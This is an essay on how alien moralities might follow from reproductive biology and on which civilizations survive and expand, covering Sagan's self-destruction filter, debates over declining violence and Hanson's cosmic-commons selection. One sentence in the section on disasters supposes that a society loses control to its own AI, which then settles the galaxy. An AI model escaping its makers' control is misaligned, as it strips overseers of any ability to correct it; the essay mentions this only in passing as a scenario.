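Many biologists now favour the monogamy hypothesis. If two parents mate only with each other for life, a helper's average relatedness to its siblings is 1/2, the same as to its own young. Natural selection then favours staying to help if this adds even slightly more surviving siblings than the number of young the helper would have had alone. If the mother mates with many males, the average falls towards 1/4, and a helper has to raise about two extra siblings to make up for each offspring it gives up. Hughes and colleagues (2008) examined mating records for 267 species of bees,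 wasps and ants, and inferred that females mated with a single male in the ancestors of all eight eusocial lineages they studied. But many monogamous animals have no sterile workers, so a nest worth defending and a low chance of breeding alone probably matter too.

Wilson eventually turned against the kinship explanation and came to think that group selection better describes cooperation in ants, bees and humans (Long Now Foundation, 2012). Connor (2023) reports in *Eusocial climbers* that academics reacted with outrage. The dispute makes little difference here, because selection would give workers a strong attachment to their colony on either account.

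An intelligent species descended from hive animals would probably not recognise a right to have children. A honeybee queen mates with ten or more males, which gives workers a reason to stop one another from breeding. With ten equally successful fathers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15, compared with 0.25 to a son of the queen. Workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Sexual morality in an intelligent hive species would focus on who may breed, and much less on fidelity or jealousy, since most individuals would never mate. Wilson thought that culture can never free itself entirely from the genes. He gave the example of celibacy, an innovation that selection works against in humans, though nearly everyone in a hive species could be celibate for millions of years.

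Equality would also be harder to argue for. Human castes are social inventions, but a termite soldier's jaws are often so large that workers have to feed it. Members of such castes might still object to shirking and think it fair for each to contribute what its body allows. They would probably mourn a queen much more than a worker, because a colony loses workers every day with little harm, while losing its only queen can destroy it. An intelligent worker might take years to train, though, and her death would then harm the colony far more than a worker ant's does.

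Most ants attack ants from other colonies, which suggests that minds from hive lineages would be hostile to outsiders, but ants recognise nestmates by smell and can accept strangers that smell right. Slave-making ants steal pupae from other nests, and the captives grow up working for their captors. In 2002 Giraud and colleagues described a supercolony of Argentine ants that stretches for 6,000 kilometres across southern Europe, in which ants from distant nests treat one another as nestmates despite being almost unrelated. Some biologists suspect that the supercolony cannot last, because selection no longer favours workers that help. It still shows that feelings that evolved for a family can extend to vast numbers of non-relatives when the signal that triggers them spreads.

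A hive species could value care for the young, self-sacrifice and duty, probably more strongly than we do. Of the human values, it would be most likely to lack protection of the individual against the group.

### Clonal species

Some animals reproduce without sex, and each daughter is a genetic copy of her mother. Relatedness within the clone is 1, so under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping another member whenever the recipient gains more offspring than the helper loses. An animal that dies to save two members of its clone leaves more copies of its genes than if it had lived and they had died.

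In a few aphid species that live in galls, which are hollow growths on plants, some of the young become soldiers that defend the gall and never breed. Most aphids are clonal for part of the year, but only about one species in a hundred produces soldiers. When an aphid dies defending its clones, they can still pass on the same genes, but being genetically identical doesn't ensure that its sacrifice helps them.

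The harmony also breaks down when individuals stop being identical. A mutation that makes one of them selfish passes only to her daughters, so it can spread while harming the rest, as cancer does in a body. Clones can also mix. Suppose a share *p* of the animals in a group belong to a helper's own clone, the rest are unrelated to it, and the helper can't tell them apart. Its average relatedness to the others is then *p*. If each act of help gives the recipient three times as many extra offspring as the helper loses, selection favors helping only while *p* is above 1/3. Abbot and colleagues (2001) found that aphids that had moved into another clone's gall did less to defend it and put more effort into growing up to breed.

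Clones can be ruthless towards outsiders. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can lay eggs that develop into near-copies of themselves. After beekeepers moved some of these bees north around 1990, descendants of a single worker began invading colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, and they have destroyed thousands of them. The invaders do little work and lay eggs, which their hosts rear until the colony collapses.

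Intelligent clones would probably still need laws and punishments to coordinate their work, even when they all wanted the same thing. In *Platythyrea punctata*, an ant whose colonies can consist entirely of clones, workers attack nestmates that start to lay eggs when the colony already has a breeder. The clones have no genetic conflict to settle, but a colony with too many breeders and too few foragers raises fewer young.

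Human kinship fades gradually, from siblings to cousins to strangers, and each marriage joins two families. Clonal kinship would drop from 1 to 0 at the edge of the clone, with no cousins or in-laws in between. The likeliest result, I'd guess from the genetics alone, is

 near-complete equality within a clone and little concern for anyone outside it. Sexual morality would have no subject at all, except perhaps rules about who may have daughters and when.

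Clones might grieve for one another even though every individual has a replacement. Segal and Bouchard (1993) found that people who had lost an identical twin reported more intense grief than those who had lost a fraternal one, which shows that people can mourn a genetic copy as an individual. This is weak evidence about a species made up of clones, because twins are too rare for selection to have shaped human feelings around them.

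Clones might also care more about the distant future. Wilson argues that selection has led humans to think only a few generations ahead, partly because sex scatters each person's genes through the population. A human passes on half of their genes to a child but only about a thousandth to any one descendant ten generations later, whereas a clone's descendant after ten generations is still almost genetically identical to her. Selection could act on this difference only if individuals' actions affected such remote descendants, which may be rare before technology.

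### Species with thousands of young

A large cod can release several million eggs in a season. If the population is steady, only about two of the eggs a female lays in her lifetime survive to breed. She cannot protect them all, so selection favours laying more. An intelligent species with this history might not regard the newly hatched as persons, or their deaths as tragedies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a well-known thought experiment about a species of this kind. He wrote it partly to illustrate points about the nature of morality. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets crystalline aliens who eat most of their children. The children can talk, and they scream as they die. Their parents love them but consider overcoming that love the noblest thing a parent can do.

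Yudkowsky gives the custom an evolutionary history. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of young in a season and began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in a common pen but could not grow enough food for them all. Any parent gained by adding more children to the pen, but the tribe raised more survivors if the adults ate most of the young early. Tribes that enforced the cull by punishing parents who hid a child or went easy on their own outcompeted the others. The emotions behind the cull later came to underlie honour and friendship as well. The aliens' word for "good" came to mean "to eat children", and their word for mercy came to mean "wrong". By the time they could have limited births instead, they no longer wanted to.

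A commenter named Carl argued in the discussion of *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* that selection would probably not produce a species that eats its own children. The tribe has to punish parents for favouring their own children, so parents can evidently recognise them. Feeding one's own young and producing only as many as one can feed is a much simpler adaptation, and many animals have it. Keeping all the children in a common pen would also reward adults who laid more eggs and farmed less. A tribe that controlled this by punishing anyone who contributed too little food would end up with roughly the right number of children, and little reason to eat them.

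Yudkowsky replied that punishment and wars of extermination between tribes could keep the custom stable. He also admitted that he had needed baby-eating aliens for the story and worked out the explanation afterwards. Carl accepted that the aliens were possible but thought them improbable, and he seems to be right. The story is better as an illustration of a general mechanism, in which a local solution to overcrowding becomes a value that outlives the problem. Human history has milder examples, such as food taboos that people keep after forgetting the reasons for them.

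A less contrived descendant of mass spawners might ignore its young until the few survivors were large enough to join the adults. Adults would then grieve for the young and grant them rights only from that age. Parents might never know which children were theirs, so inheritance and family loyalty, a common source of human inequality, would matter little. Friendship and reciprocity between adults could develop as they did in humans, because neither depends on parenthood. Sympathy is more doubtful. Darwin thought the social instincts probably developed from the affection between parents and young that stay together for a long time. Shoaling fish live in groups without such a history, but nobody has shown that shoaling leads to concern for others.

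### Solitary, short-lived animals

The common octopus has about 500 million neurons and lives for a year or two. A female lays more than 100,000 eggs, guards them without eating until they hatch, and then dies. The hatchlings drift away in the plankton. They never meet their mother and are unlikely to settle near a sibling, so almost none of the mechanisms that favour cooperation can operate. Octopuses sometimes eat each other, and a female may eat the male after mating.

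If a solitary animal like the octopus became far more intelligent without becoming more social, it would probably have no conscience in Darwin's sense. Darwin supposed that unsocial animals feel sympathy only for their own young, and an octopus has little time even with those. It would see every other individual as an outsider, so it would have no group in which to apply equality, and it would know no one long enough to grieve for them. Its closest thing to a right might be a claim to be left alone. It could still be curious, since octopuses explore and handle objects they can't eat.

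Solitary habits are somewhat flexible, however. At two sites in Jervis Bay, Australia, octopuses live close together and sometimes throw silt and shells at one another. In an experiment by Fiorito and Scotto (1992), octopuses that had watched a trained octopus choose a ball of one colour tended to choose the same colour, although critics have questioned the result. A lineage like this could become social if dens were scarce or its members began to live longer. Its descendants might cooperate by explicit agreement but still prefer to be alone, and their morality might consist largely of keeping promises and respecting boundaries.

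### Which of them could build technology

These moralities matter to the comparison with humans only if the species that hold them can develop technology. Wilson considered whether there is only one route to a civilization based on culture. That route might require communication by sight and sound, a brain of at least ten billion neurons and a social life more like a mammal's than an insect's. All civilizations would then be roughly humanlike, and Wilson thought one could derive a universal ethics by studying them. He very much doubted that there was only one route. If there are several, he expected each species to have its own inborn moral tendencies.

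Neither view has much evidence, because we know of only one species that has developed advanced technology. Barkow's argument that technology depends on accumulated culture is better supported. Culture accumulates only if individuals live long enough to master difficult skills and overlap with the young long enough to pass them on.

Octopuses live short lives, and their young drift away after hatching, so one generation cannot teach the next. A longer life alone would not solve this, and a marine species would also have to work metal without fire. But culture can exist even if adults don't live in groups. Orangutans spend most of their adult lives alone, yet the young stay with their mothers for about eight years, and populations differ in their use of tools in ways that van Schaik and colleagues (2003) attributed to learning. A solitary species with long childhoods could therefore accumulate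 some knowledge, though it would lose a discovery whenever a mother died before teaching it.

Parents that spawn ten thousand young cannot spend ten years teaching each one. If most of the young die, they have to die before adults start teaching them and before they grow large brains that would go to waste. Yudkowsky avoids this waste by giving his aliens small brains that take few resources to grow. A more likely technological species would have two stages of life, with expendable larvae and a few carefully taught survivors. Those survivors would be hard to replace, so adults would have the same reason to protect them that humans have to protect their children. The bond between teacher and pupil might replace the bond between parent and child.

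Hive species have much better prospects. Their generations overlap, their nests protect the young, and they already divide labour. Termites and leafcutter ants have farmed fungus for tens of millions of years, although they inherit most of the necessary behaviour instead of learning it. Some social insects do learn from one another. Franks and Richardson (2006) found that *Temnothorax* ants that know the way to food slow down and wait for a follower learning the route, which meets a common definition of teaching. Bridges and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a puzzle box that took two steps to open. No bees worked it out on their own, even with up to 24 days of access, but some learned the whole sequence from a trained bee.

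Naked mole-rats live in colonies with a single breeding queen, which shows that mammals, like insects, can form hive-like societies. Barker and colleagues (2021) found that each colony has its own dialect of chirps, and that pups fostered into another colony learn that colony's dialect.

The main obstacle for hive species is probably the resources that intelligence requires. A honeybee has about a million neurons, a ten-thousandth of Wilson's threshold. Large colonies do well with many easily replaced workers that follow simple rules, and a worker with a big brain and a long childhood would take more food and time to raise. Colonies with fewer, longer-lived workers would therefore be more likely to develop technology, and each worker's death would be a real loss to them. Such a species might come to protect individual workers because they are hard to replace, as an army protects its pilots,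 without ever granting them a right to breed.

Clones could teach as well as anyone, but a clonal lineage might die out before it evolved intelligence. On Earth, few lineages of complex animals have lasted long without sex. Sex creates new combinations of genes, which helps a population adapt as its parasites evolve. Clonal aliens may therefore be rare unless they alternate between sexual and clonal reproduction, as aphids do, or began cloning themselves once they had the technology.

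The need for teaching thus rules out the strangest combinations, such as an engineer who has never met another of its kind. It also makes some attachment to the young and some respect for experienced adults likely in any species that develops technology. It constrains sexual morality, equality and the treatment of outsiders far less, because an apprentice can learn metallurgy equally well from a parent, a sterile aunt or a clone.

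## Whether a civilization must be peaceful to last

A species that can teach its young to work metal may eventually learn to make weapons that could kill everyone on its planet. Many writers on extraterrestrial life think aggressive civilizations destroy themselves this way, so any civilization that has lasted a long time must have outgrown aggression, whether its ancestors lived like ants or like apes. Self-destruction probably does eliminate some aggressive civilizations. But there is little time for this to happen if civilizations settle other worlds early, and a civilization can avoid destroying itself without being kind.

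### Sagan's argument

The astronomer Carl Sagan did most to popularize the idea. In 1963 he published a paper on interstellar spaceflight, partly in response to the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, who had made a very pessimistic estimate of how many civilizations exist. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan described planets whose inhabitants discover science and soon have the power to save or take lives on a vast scale. Some of them set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

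Sagan applied similar reasoning to machines in a 1983 paper with William Newman. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that any advanced civilization would send out probes that copy themselves, and that the absence of probes here shows no such civilizations exist. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, Sagan and Newman replied that building the probes would be suicidal, so civilizations that survive don't build them. Their reason, according to a forum post titled *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, was that a copying error could produce probes that ignored any limit on their numbers or wiped out their makers' home world. Sagan and Newman also thought that a civilization that had learned to live with weapons of mass destruction would be used to respecting other groups, so it would probably respect strangers.

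The argument assumes that technology good enough for interstellar travel also gives a society the means to destroy itself, and that those means spread to many groups within it. It also assumes that aggressive societies are more likely than restrained ones to use those means, and that aggressive societies have no survival advantage that offsets this risk. If so, the older a civilization is, the more likely it is to be restrained.

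The physicist and novelist David Brin finds this argument suspiciously convenient. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), he points out that people who believe intelligent life is common have to explain why we have heard from nobody, and mass self-destruction would explain it. He adds that Sagan, who warned about nuclear winter, had clear political and moral motives. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, similarly complain that many discussions of contact assume a scenario drawn from the author's hopes and fears. But a convenient argument can still be sound, and a simple model shows when this one is.

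### The filter in numbers

Suppose that violent civilizations face a 5 percent risk of destruction per century and peaceful ones 0.5 percent, and that violent ones start out nine times as common. These figures are only for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. After *t* centuries, the peaceful share of the survivors is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.995^t}{0.1 \times 0.995^t + 0.9 \times 0.95^t}$$

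Given a modest difference in risk, about 5 of 900 violent civilizations (0.6 percent) and 61 of 100 peaceful ones (61 percent) remain after 100 centuries. About 92 percent of the survivors are therefore peaceful.

However, peaceful civilizations become the majority only after about 4,800 years, roughly the time since the first pyramids were built. The result also depends on the size of the risks, not only their ratio. If the risks were 0.5 percent and 0.05 percent per century, violent civilizations would still be ten times as likely to perish in any century, but after 100 centuries only 15 percent of survivors would be peaceful.

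Settling other worlds could stop the filter against violent civilizations early. In the opening chapter of Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), the psychologist Albert Harrison expects some civilizations to last millions of years, partly because a catastrophe on one planet cannot destroy a widely dispersed civilization. But dispersal helps violent civilizations most, because they were in more danger on a single planet. If settlement makes violent and peaceful civilizations equally likely to die out, the peaceful share stops changing, however high or low that shared risk is.

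| Centuries before the risks become equal | Violent survivors (of 900) | Peaceful survivors (of 100) | Peaceful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 696 | 98 | 12% |
| 10 | 539 | 95 | 15% |
| 20 | 323 | 90 | 22% |
| 50 | 69 | 78 | 53% |
| 100 | 5 | 61 | 92% |

On Earth, the first nuclear explosion came only twelve years before the first satellite. A self-sufficient settlement on another world is much harder to build than a satellite, but 10,000 years seems a very long delay for a species that already has rockets. With a delay of 1,000 years, 85 percent of survivors would be violent.

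The risks might not become equal, because settled worlds can fight one another, but a war would have to reach every settlement to end the civilization. If ten worlds each had an independent 5 percent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten trillion. Real wars would make those chances less independent, but distance would make it hard to kill everyone.

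The filter works longest on civilizations that stay on one planet for thousands of years, and these will also control the fewest stars.

Peaceful civilizations may also turn violent. Suppose that value drift turns 1 percent of the surviving peaceful civilizations violent each century, and no violent ones become peaceful. With the original risks, the peaceful share could then never rise above 78 percent, however long the filter ran. In Sagan's account, civilizations change only from violent to peaceful. If many violent societies do reform in time, the peaceful share would be higher than in the basic model.

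Not every disaster removes a civilization for good. The survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, with or without new values. A society could also lose control to its own AI, which might settle the galaxy after its makers were gone.

### What kind of restraint survives

In the model, "peaceful" means only that a civilization has a low risk of destroying itself. Kindness can keep that risk low, but so can deterrence, as when two hostile blocs avoid war because neither would survive it. A world government could disarm everyone else, a surveillance state could catch anyone building a weapon, and a hive species might never have had internal enemies. If a fifth of low-risk civilizations were kind and the rest were safe for other reasons, 92 percent of the survivors in the basic model would count as peaceful, but only about 18 percent would be kind.

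These methods may not work equally well over long periods. To keep the risk of destruction to 0.5 percent per century, deterrence would have to fail no more than about once in 20,000 years on average, despite technical faults and changes of leadership. A single government avoids this problem but could be brutal. Kindness is less reliable if technology puts world-ending weapons within the reach of individuals. In a population of 10 billion, if each person had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of using such a weapon, the total risk would be about 1 percent per century, twice that of the peaceful civilizations in the model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that a society in this position would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. If he is right, the filter may favour civilizations that control their members over those whose members are kind.

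Harrison is more hopeful. He contrasts a "paranoid" view, that authoritarian societies relying on threats and force last longest, with a "pronoid" view, that such societies provoke rebellion at home and alliances against them abroad. He thinks the evidence supports the pronoid view. The share of people living in democracies rose from 4 percent in 1840 to 57 percent in 2000, and the political scientist Bruce Russett found no wars between democracies in his sample. In mathematical models, states that never started wars but defended one another outlasted states with more selfish policies.

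This is reasonable evidence that cooperation can help a state survive among other states, but weaker evidence about what helps a whole planet's civilization survive. The trend covers less than two centuries, during which the democracies influenced one another and won two world wars together. An authoritarian world government would face no foreign alliances, and automated surveillance might prevent the rebellions that Harrison expects.

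Democracies at peace with one another have also been quite violent towards others. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022) lists 14 invasions by the United States since 1915, more than for any other country. So even the best human example of lasting peace gives little support to Sagan and Newman's expectation that a civilization at peace with itself would respect strangers.

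Even if warlike civilizations tend to destroy themselves, that is no reason to expect the survivors to be peaceful toward other planets. A war at home is dangerous to the aggressor because it lives on the same planet as its victims, who may have similar weapons. Attacking a distant planet whose inhabitants lack spaceflight carries no such risk. Robert Freitas, in his book on extraterrestrial civilizations at xenology.info, estimates that a lethal dose of neutron radiation over all of Earth's land would take about 10²⁰ joules. A civilization that used the whole output of a star like the Sun would collect that much in less than a millionth of a second. Freitas suggests that ruthless expansionist or totalitarian governments might routinely sterilize planets. That is speculation, but such a government could do this many times without raising its own risk of extinction.

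Barkow, in his own chapter of Vakoch's collection, adds that an alien species may have had to compete with another intelligent species and become hostile to outsiders as a result. If it won, its planet would be peaceful. Scientific American's *Galactic Extremism* points out that natural selection produces variation, and suggests that unusually ruthless or fanatical groups might be the ones that expand into interstellar space. A civilization could then be peaceful on average but send out its least peaceful members.

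### Whether humans are becoming less violent

Human history should offer a small test of the argument, because humans have had nuclear weapons for eight decades without destroying themselves. Harrison thinks humanity may be passing through a "technological adolescence", and relies heavily on the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined. According to figures Harrison takes from Michael Shermer, war caused up to 30 percent of deaths in some pre-modern states, about 2.5 percent in seventeenth-century western Europe, and about half that in Europe and the United States in the twentieth century.

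Pinker adjusts the death tolls of past wars for the size of the world's population. The Second World War killed about 55 million people by his count, but ranks ninth on his list of the worst wars and atrocities. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China comes first, with the equivalent of 429 million deaths in the world's mid-twentieth-century population.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dispute the claim that war has declined. They collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Estimates of deaths in China's An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million, with a middle estimate of 13 million. Population counts in China fell after the rebellion, but this may be partly because fewer officials were left to count people. Pinker starts from the highest estimate and adjusts it for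 the growth in world population to get 429 million. The middle estimate would reduce that to about 155 million, which is still well above his figure for the Second World War but no longer first on his list.

Cirillo and Taleb's main objection is that the largest wars are so rare that sixty years without one is very little evidence that they have become less frequent. In the unadjusted data, wars that killed at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. If these wars happen at random at a constant average rate, the chance of a gap of at least sixty years is e^(−60/93), or about 52 percent. Adjusting for population shortens the average gap to about 35 years, but the chance of a gap that long is still about 18 percent.

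War deaths also have a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. The average so far usually understates the true average, because the worst possible event has probably not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb correct for this using the fact that no war can kill more people than exist, and they estimate that the true average is at least one and a half times the recorded one. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats their conclusion that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing.

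That claim is stronger than their data support. In the 2015 paper, Cirillo and Taleb write that present data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change in violence. Large wars are so rare that failing to find a trend in them is not good evidence that no trend exists. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from a different set of wars. He calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance.

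The two sides are partly measuring different things. Murder, torture and the share of people who die in war could all have fallen while the chance of a catastrophic war stayed the same. A dataset that contains only large conflicts doesn't weaken Pinker's evidence on murder and torture. But Sagan's filter depends on catastrophic war, so Cirillo and Taleb's doubts matter more here. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein, whom Harrison also cites, provides a more relevant sign of progress. The United States and the Soviet Union each had 30,000 to 40,000 strategic nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, but by 2010 the United States had about 5,000 and Russia about 9,000. The remaining weapons could still kill an enormous number of people.

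Even a clear decline in violence would be hard to interpret as evidence. Only species that have survived can study their own history, so any species that does will find that it has avoided destruction so far, even if it was just lucky.

### A count of hostile civilizations

Caballero tried to estimate from the human record how dangerous it would be to send radio messages to other planets. He assumed that aliens are as likely to invade us as we would be to invade them.

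For each of the 51 countries that had invaded another between 1915 and 2022, Caballero multiplied its share of all invasions by its share of world military spending. He divided the total by the world's 195 countries to get a probability of 0.026 percent, which he raised to 0.028 percent to allow for error. Over the past fifty years, invasions had become rarer by about 1.15 percent a year while energy use grew. He assumed these trends would continue for the roughly 260 years he thinks humanity needs to reach a power consumption of 10¹⁶ watts, the level at which he assumes nearby interstellar travel becomes possible. That reduces the probability to 0.0014 percent. He multiplied this by 15,785, an upper estimate of the number of civilizations in our galaxy by the Italian scientist Claudio Maccone, to get 0.22 hostile civilizations.

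The arithmetic is correct, but 0.026 percent isn't the probability of anything in particular. It has no time period attached, and it would halve if the world had another 195 countries that never invaded anyone. The United States accounts for about two thirds of it. The later reduction assumes that the decline in invasions is real and will last for centuries, which is much the same inference that Cirillo and Taleb reject for large wars. Without that reduction, the method gives about 4.4 hostile civilizations.

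The estimate also treats hostility as a fixed chance per civilization. One could just as reasonably assume that civilizations resemble countries. Within about a century, 51 of 195 countries, or 26 percent, invaded another, and that rate would make about 4,100 of Maccone's civilizations hostile. The two answers use the same list of wars but differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, so the list is almost no evidence about aliens. Caballero presents his figures as a starting point for debate, but they are too fragile to support his suggestion that we could send up to 18,000 messages before the risk matched that of a globally catastrophic asteroid.

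### Growth that cannot last

Even a peaceful civilization could ruin itself by growing too fast. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that civilizations that grow exponentially either collapse or slow down. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had ample time to cross the galaxy. They think the puzzle assumes rapid growth, and that human experience makes this assumption doubtful. Some human societies exhausted their resources and shrank, as they believe happened on Easter Island, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, never grew exponentially. If they are right, the absence of visible aliens rules out only lasting rapid growth, and slow-growing civilizations or the remnants of collapsed ones could still exist.

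Exponential growth has to end. A civilization that already used all the energy of one star and increased its use by 1 percent a year would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,700 years. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the civilization could not reach most of those stars in time.

But a civilization can keep spreading after it stops growing exponentially. Haqq-Misra and Baum quote an estimate that settlers whose frontier moved at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. At a hundredth of that speed, they would take 65 million years, still less than 1 percent of the galactic disk's age of about 10 billion years. Slow growth explains why we see no aliens only if it is extraordinarily slow or eventually stops.

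Some writers expect growth to stop. Newman and Sagan's *Galactic Civilizations* (1978) studied how population growth would affect the spread of civilizations. In a later paper, they suggested that truly advanced cultures would keep their populations constant. Brin, in *Xenology*, accuses them of making excuses for extraterrestrials. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes the sustainability argument to imply that any viable alien society will tend to keep its economy steady or shrinking. It cites a 2022 paper by Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett, who propose that civilizations either burn out or choose stability and well-being over growth and stop trying to expand.

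Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves claim less. They say that a slow-growing civilization could still settle other planets, and that a fast-growing one could fill the galaxy and then slow down. But they take the lack of observed alien civilizations as a sign that none has done so in our galaxy.

If this filter works, long-lived aliens would be careful with resources, or at least have institutions that make them careful. This is a narrow prediction about their values, because a society could ration energy and limit births out of concern for its descendants or because a ruling caste wanted to keep its position for a million years. It could also run a sustainable system of slavery. And a civilization that gave up expansion would leave nearly all the stars to any neighbour that had not.

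## Which values spread furthest through space

If expansionist civilizations use most of the stars, the universe's future depends mostly on their values. Expansion must favour the desire to expand. It is much less certain that it also favours indifference to suffering, as some writers think, because societies with very different aims can all have good reasons to spread quickly.

### Burning the cosmic commons

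In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who send out self-reproducing "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so whoever reaches one first keeps it. Colonists differ in their values, or their values mutate, and each colony acts on its own. Waves of colonization start far enough apart that selection shapes each one before they meet.

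Suppose one colony waits until it can build 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive the journey. Another leaves sooner, when it can afford only 100, and one survives. The second lineage doesn't multiply, but it reaches the next empty oasis first, and in time its descendants form the leading edge. The edge stops speeding up only when no lineage could go faster without dying out. Hanson writes this as a maximization problem:

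$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{R}{C A} \geq 1$$

Here *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, *T* is the time between landings, *R* is the resources available for launching seeds, *C* is the resources each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds launched for each seed that survives. At the solution, exactly one seed per oasis survives on average.

Colonists at the edge therefore end up valuing whatever keeps them there, regardless of what their ancestors wanted. Hanson expects those who fall behind to keep these preferences and rush to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, which stand for resources such as starlight that may not support fast growth.

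The argument is weaker as a prediction about the universe as a whole, because slower settlers with different values could follow the first wave and use the resources it left. Hanson calls this perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. The colonists who travel furthest might then use only a small part of the resources.

The argument also holds only if there are many generations and a steady supply of variation. If each hop covers ten light-years, a wave that crosses a billion light-years passes through 100 million generations. But probes might fly straight from one galaxy to another, and *Space races* points out that such long-range settlement involves few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. In an email discussion of his paper, Hanson (1998) admitted that it wasn't clear how much such colonists would mutate.

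Coordination could prevent the race. Hanson writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the mix of "personalities" on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would have to coordinate early because, as Hanson explained in another 1998 email, once colonists get ahead of the wave, the effort needed to catch them rises roughly exponentially with the length of their lead.

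### Selection within and between civilizations

In 2023 Jim Buhler generalized Hanson's idea as the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. The thesis is that some values lead to more expansion than others, so we should expect those values, other things being equal, to be more common among the civilizations or AIs that control the most resources. Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is.

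Buhler distinguishes two kinds of selection. Within a civilization, factions that settle more territory gain more resources and influence. Between civilizations, those whose goals favour expansion get more space. He thinks selection within civilizations has far more opportunity to shape values, unless early value lock-in ends it.

One reader doubted that even this selection would be strong. The reader argued that it requires many different agents competing for a long time, and that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more power-hungry than average. Buhler replied that the relevant race hasn't begun. He imagined an AI that stays under its makers' control and helps each group in proportion to its size. A group that insists on settling space safely would then fall behind a group that doesn't. If members of the careful group joined the faster one to make it more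 careful, the others might push them out for slowing things down, leaving only those who had stopped objecting.

Buhler applies the same reasoning to suffering. Agents who count only positive value have little reason to hesitate to expand, since more territory gives them more of what they want. Agents who also fear creating suffering have to consider whether settlement will cause it, for instance in new populations or in the minds that run the probes. They may pause to investigate, expand more slowly or stay home, so over time the territory goes to agents without this concern.

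Suppose settling a galaxy would create 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering. An agent who counts only happiness values this at +10, one who weights the two equally values it at +6, and one who gives suffering three times the weight values it at 10 − 12, or −2. With these made-up numbers, an agent would decline to settle the galaxy only if it weighted suffering more than two and a half times as heavily as happiness. Agents who give suffering less weight than that might still settle less space than others if they deliberate before expanding.

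### How much a pause costs

Suppose two civilizations are a distance *D* apart and expand at the same speed *v*, written as a fraction of the speed of light. One starts immediately, while the other spends *T* years reflecting on whether expansion would be good. Whichever civilization reaches a galaxy first keeps it.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out the geometry of this kind of race. The boundary is a hyperboloid that curves around the late starter. When both sides can eventually travel much further than the distance between them, and the pause is short enough to ignore the universe's expansion while it lasts, his formulas for the two volumes simplify. The late starter's share of the total is approximately

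$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{vT}{D}\right)$$

The head start is *vT*, the distance the first civilization covers during the pause. If this distance equals *D*, the first civilization reaches the second's home before the second has left. In the table, *v* is half the speed of light.

| Distance apart | Length of pause | Share for the side that paused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion light-years | 1 million years | 49.98% |
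| 1 billion light-years | 100 million years | 47.5% |
| 1 billion light-years | 1 billion years | about 25% |
| 10 light-years | 1 year | 47.5% |
| 10 light-years | 10 years | 25% |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | nothing |

A civilization whose nearest rival is a billion light-years away could spend a million years on moral philosophy and lose almost no territory. Rival civilizations probably start at dates that differ by far more than that, so luck in timing would matter more than time spent reflecting. But a faction with a rival at a neighbouring star would lose everything if it delayed for twenty years. The selection against caution that Buhler describes is therefore a serious concern within a civilization but almost negligible between distant ones, as long as the cautious civilization eventually expands.

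A lasting difference in speed matters more than a pause. The volume a civilization can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, so one that always travels 10 percent below its top speed will reach only 73 percent of the volume it could have, even with no rival in the way. But advanced civilizations may all travel at about the same speed. Olson assumes that both sides reach the same practical limit, which seems reasonable if they have had millions of years to improve their engines. Civilizations with a mild preference for expansion would then travel as fast as those obsessed with it.

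### Expand first, decide later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, made the best-known reply to Hanson's argument in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread. One might expect the Locusts to take nearly everything, since the Eudaimonians stop to build worthwhile societies.

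But the Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they have claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then turn to making people happy. Their probes would need some extra instructions, but a probe already has to carry an AI and a vast store of technical information. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow travel by about a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, roughly 600 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Chance events such as collisions with debris would matter more.

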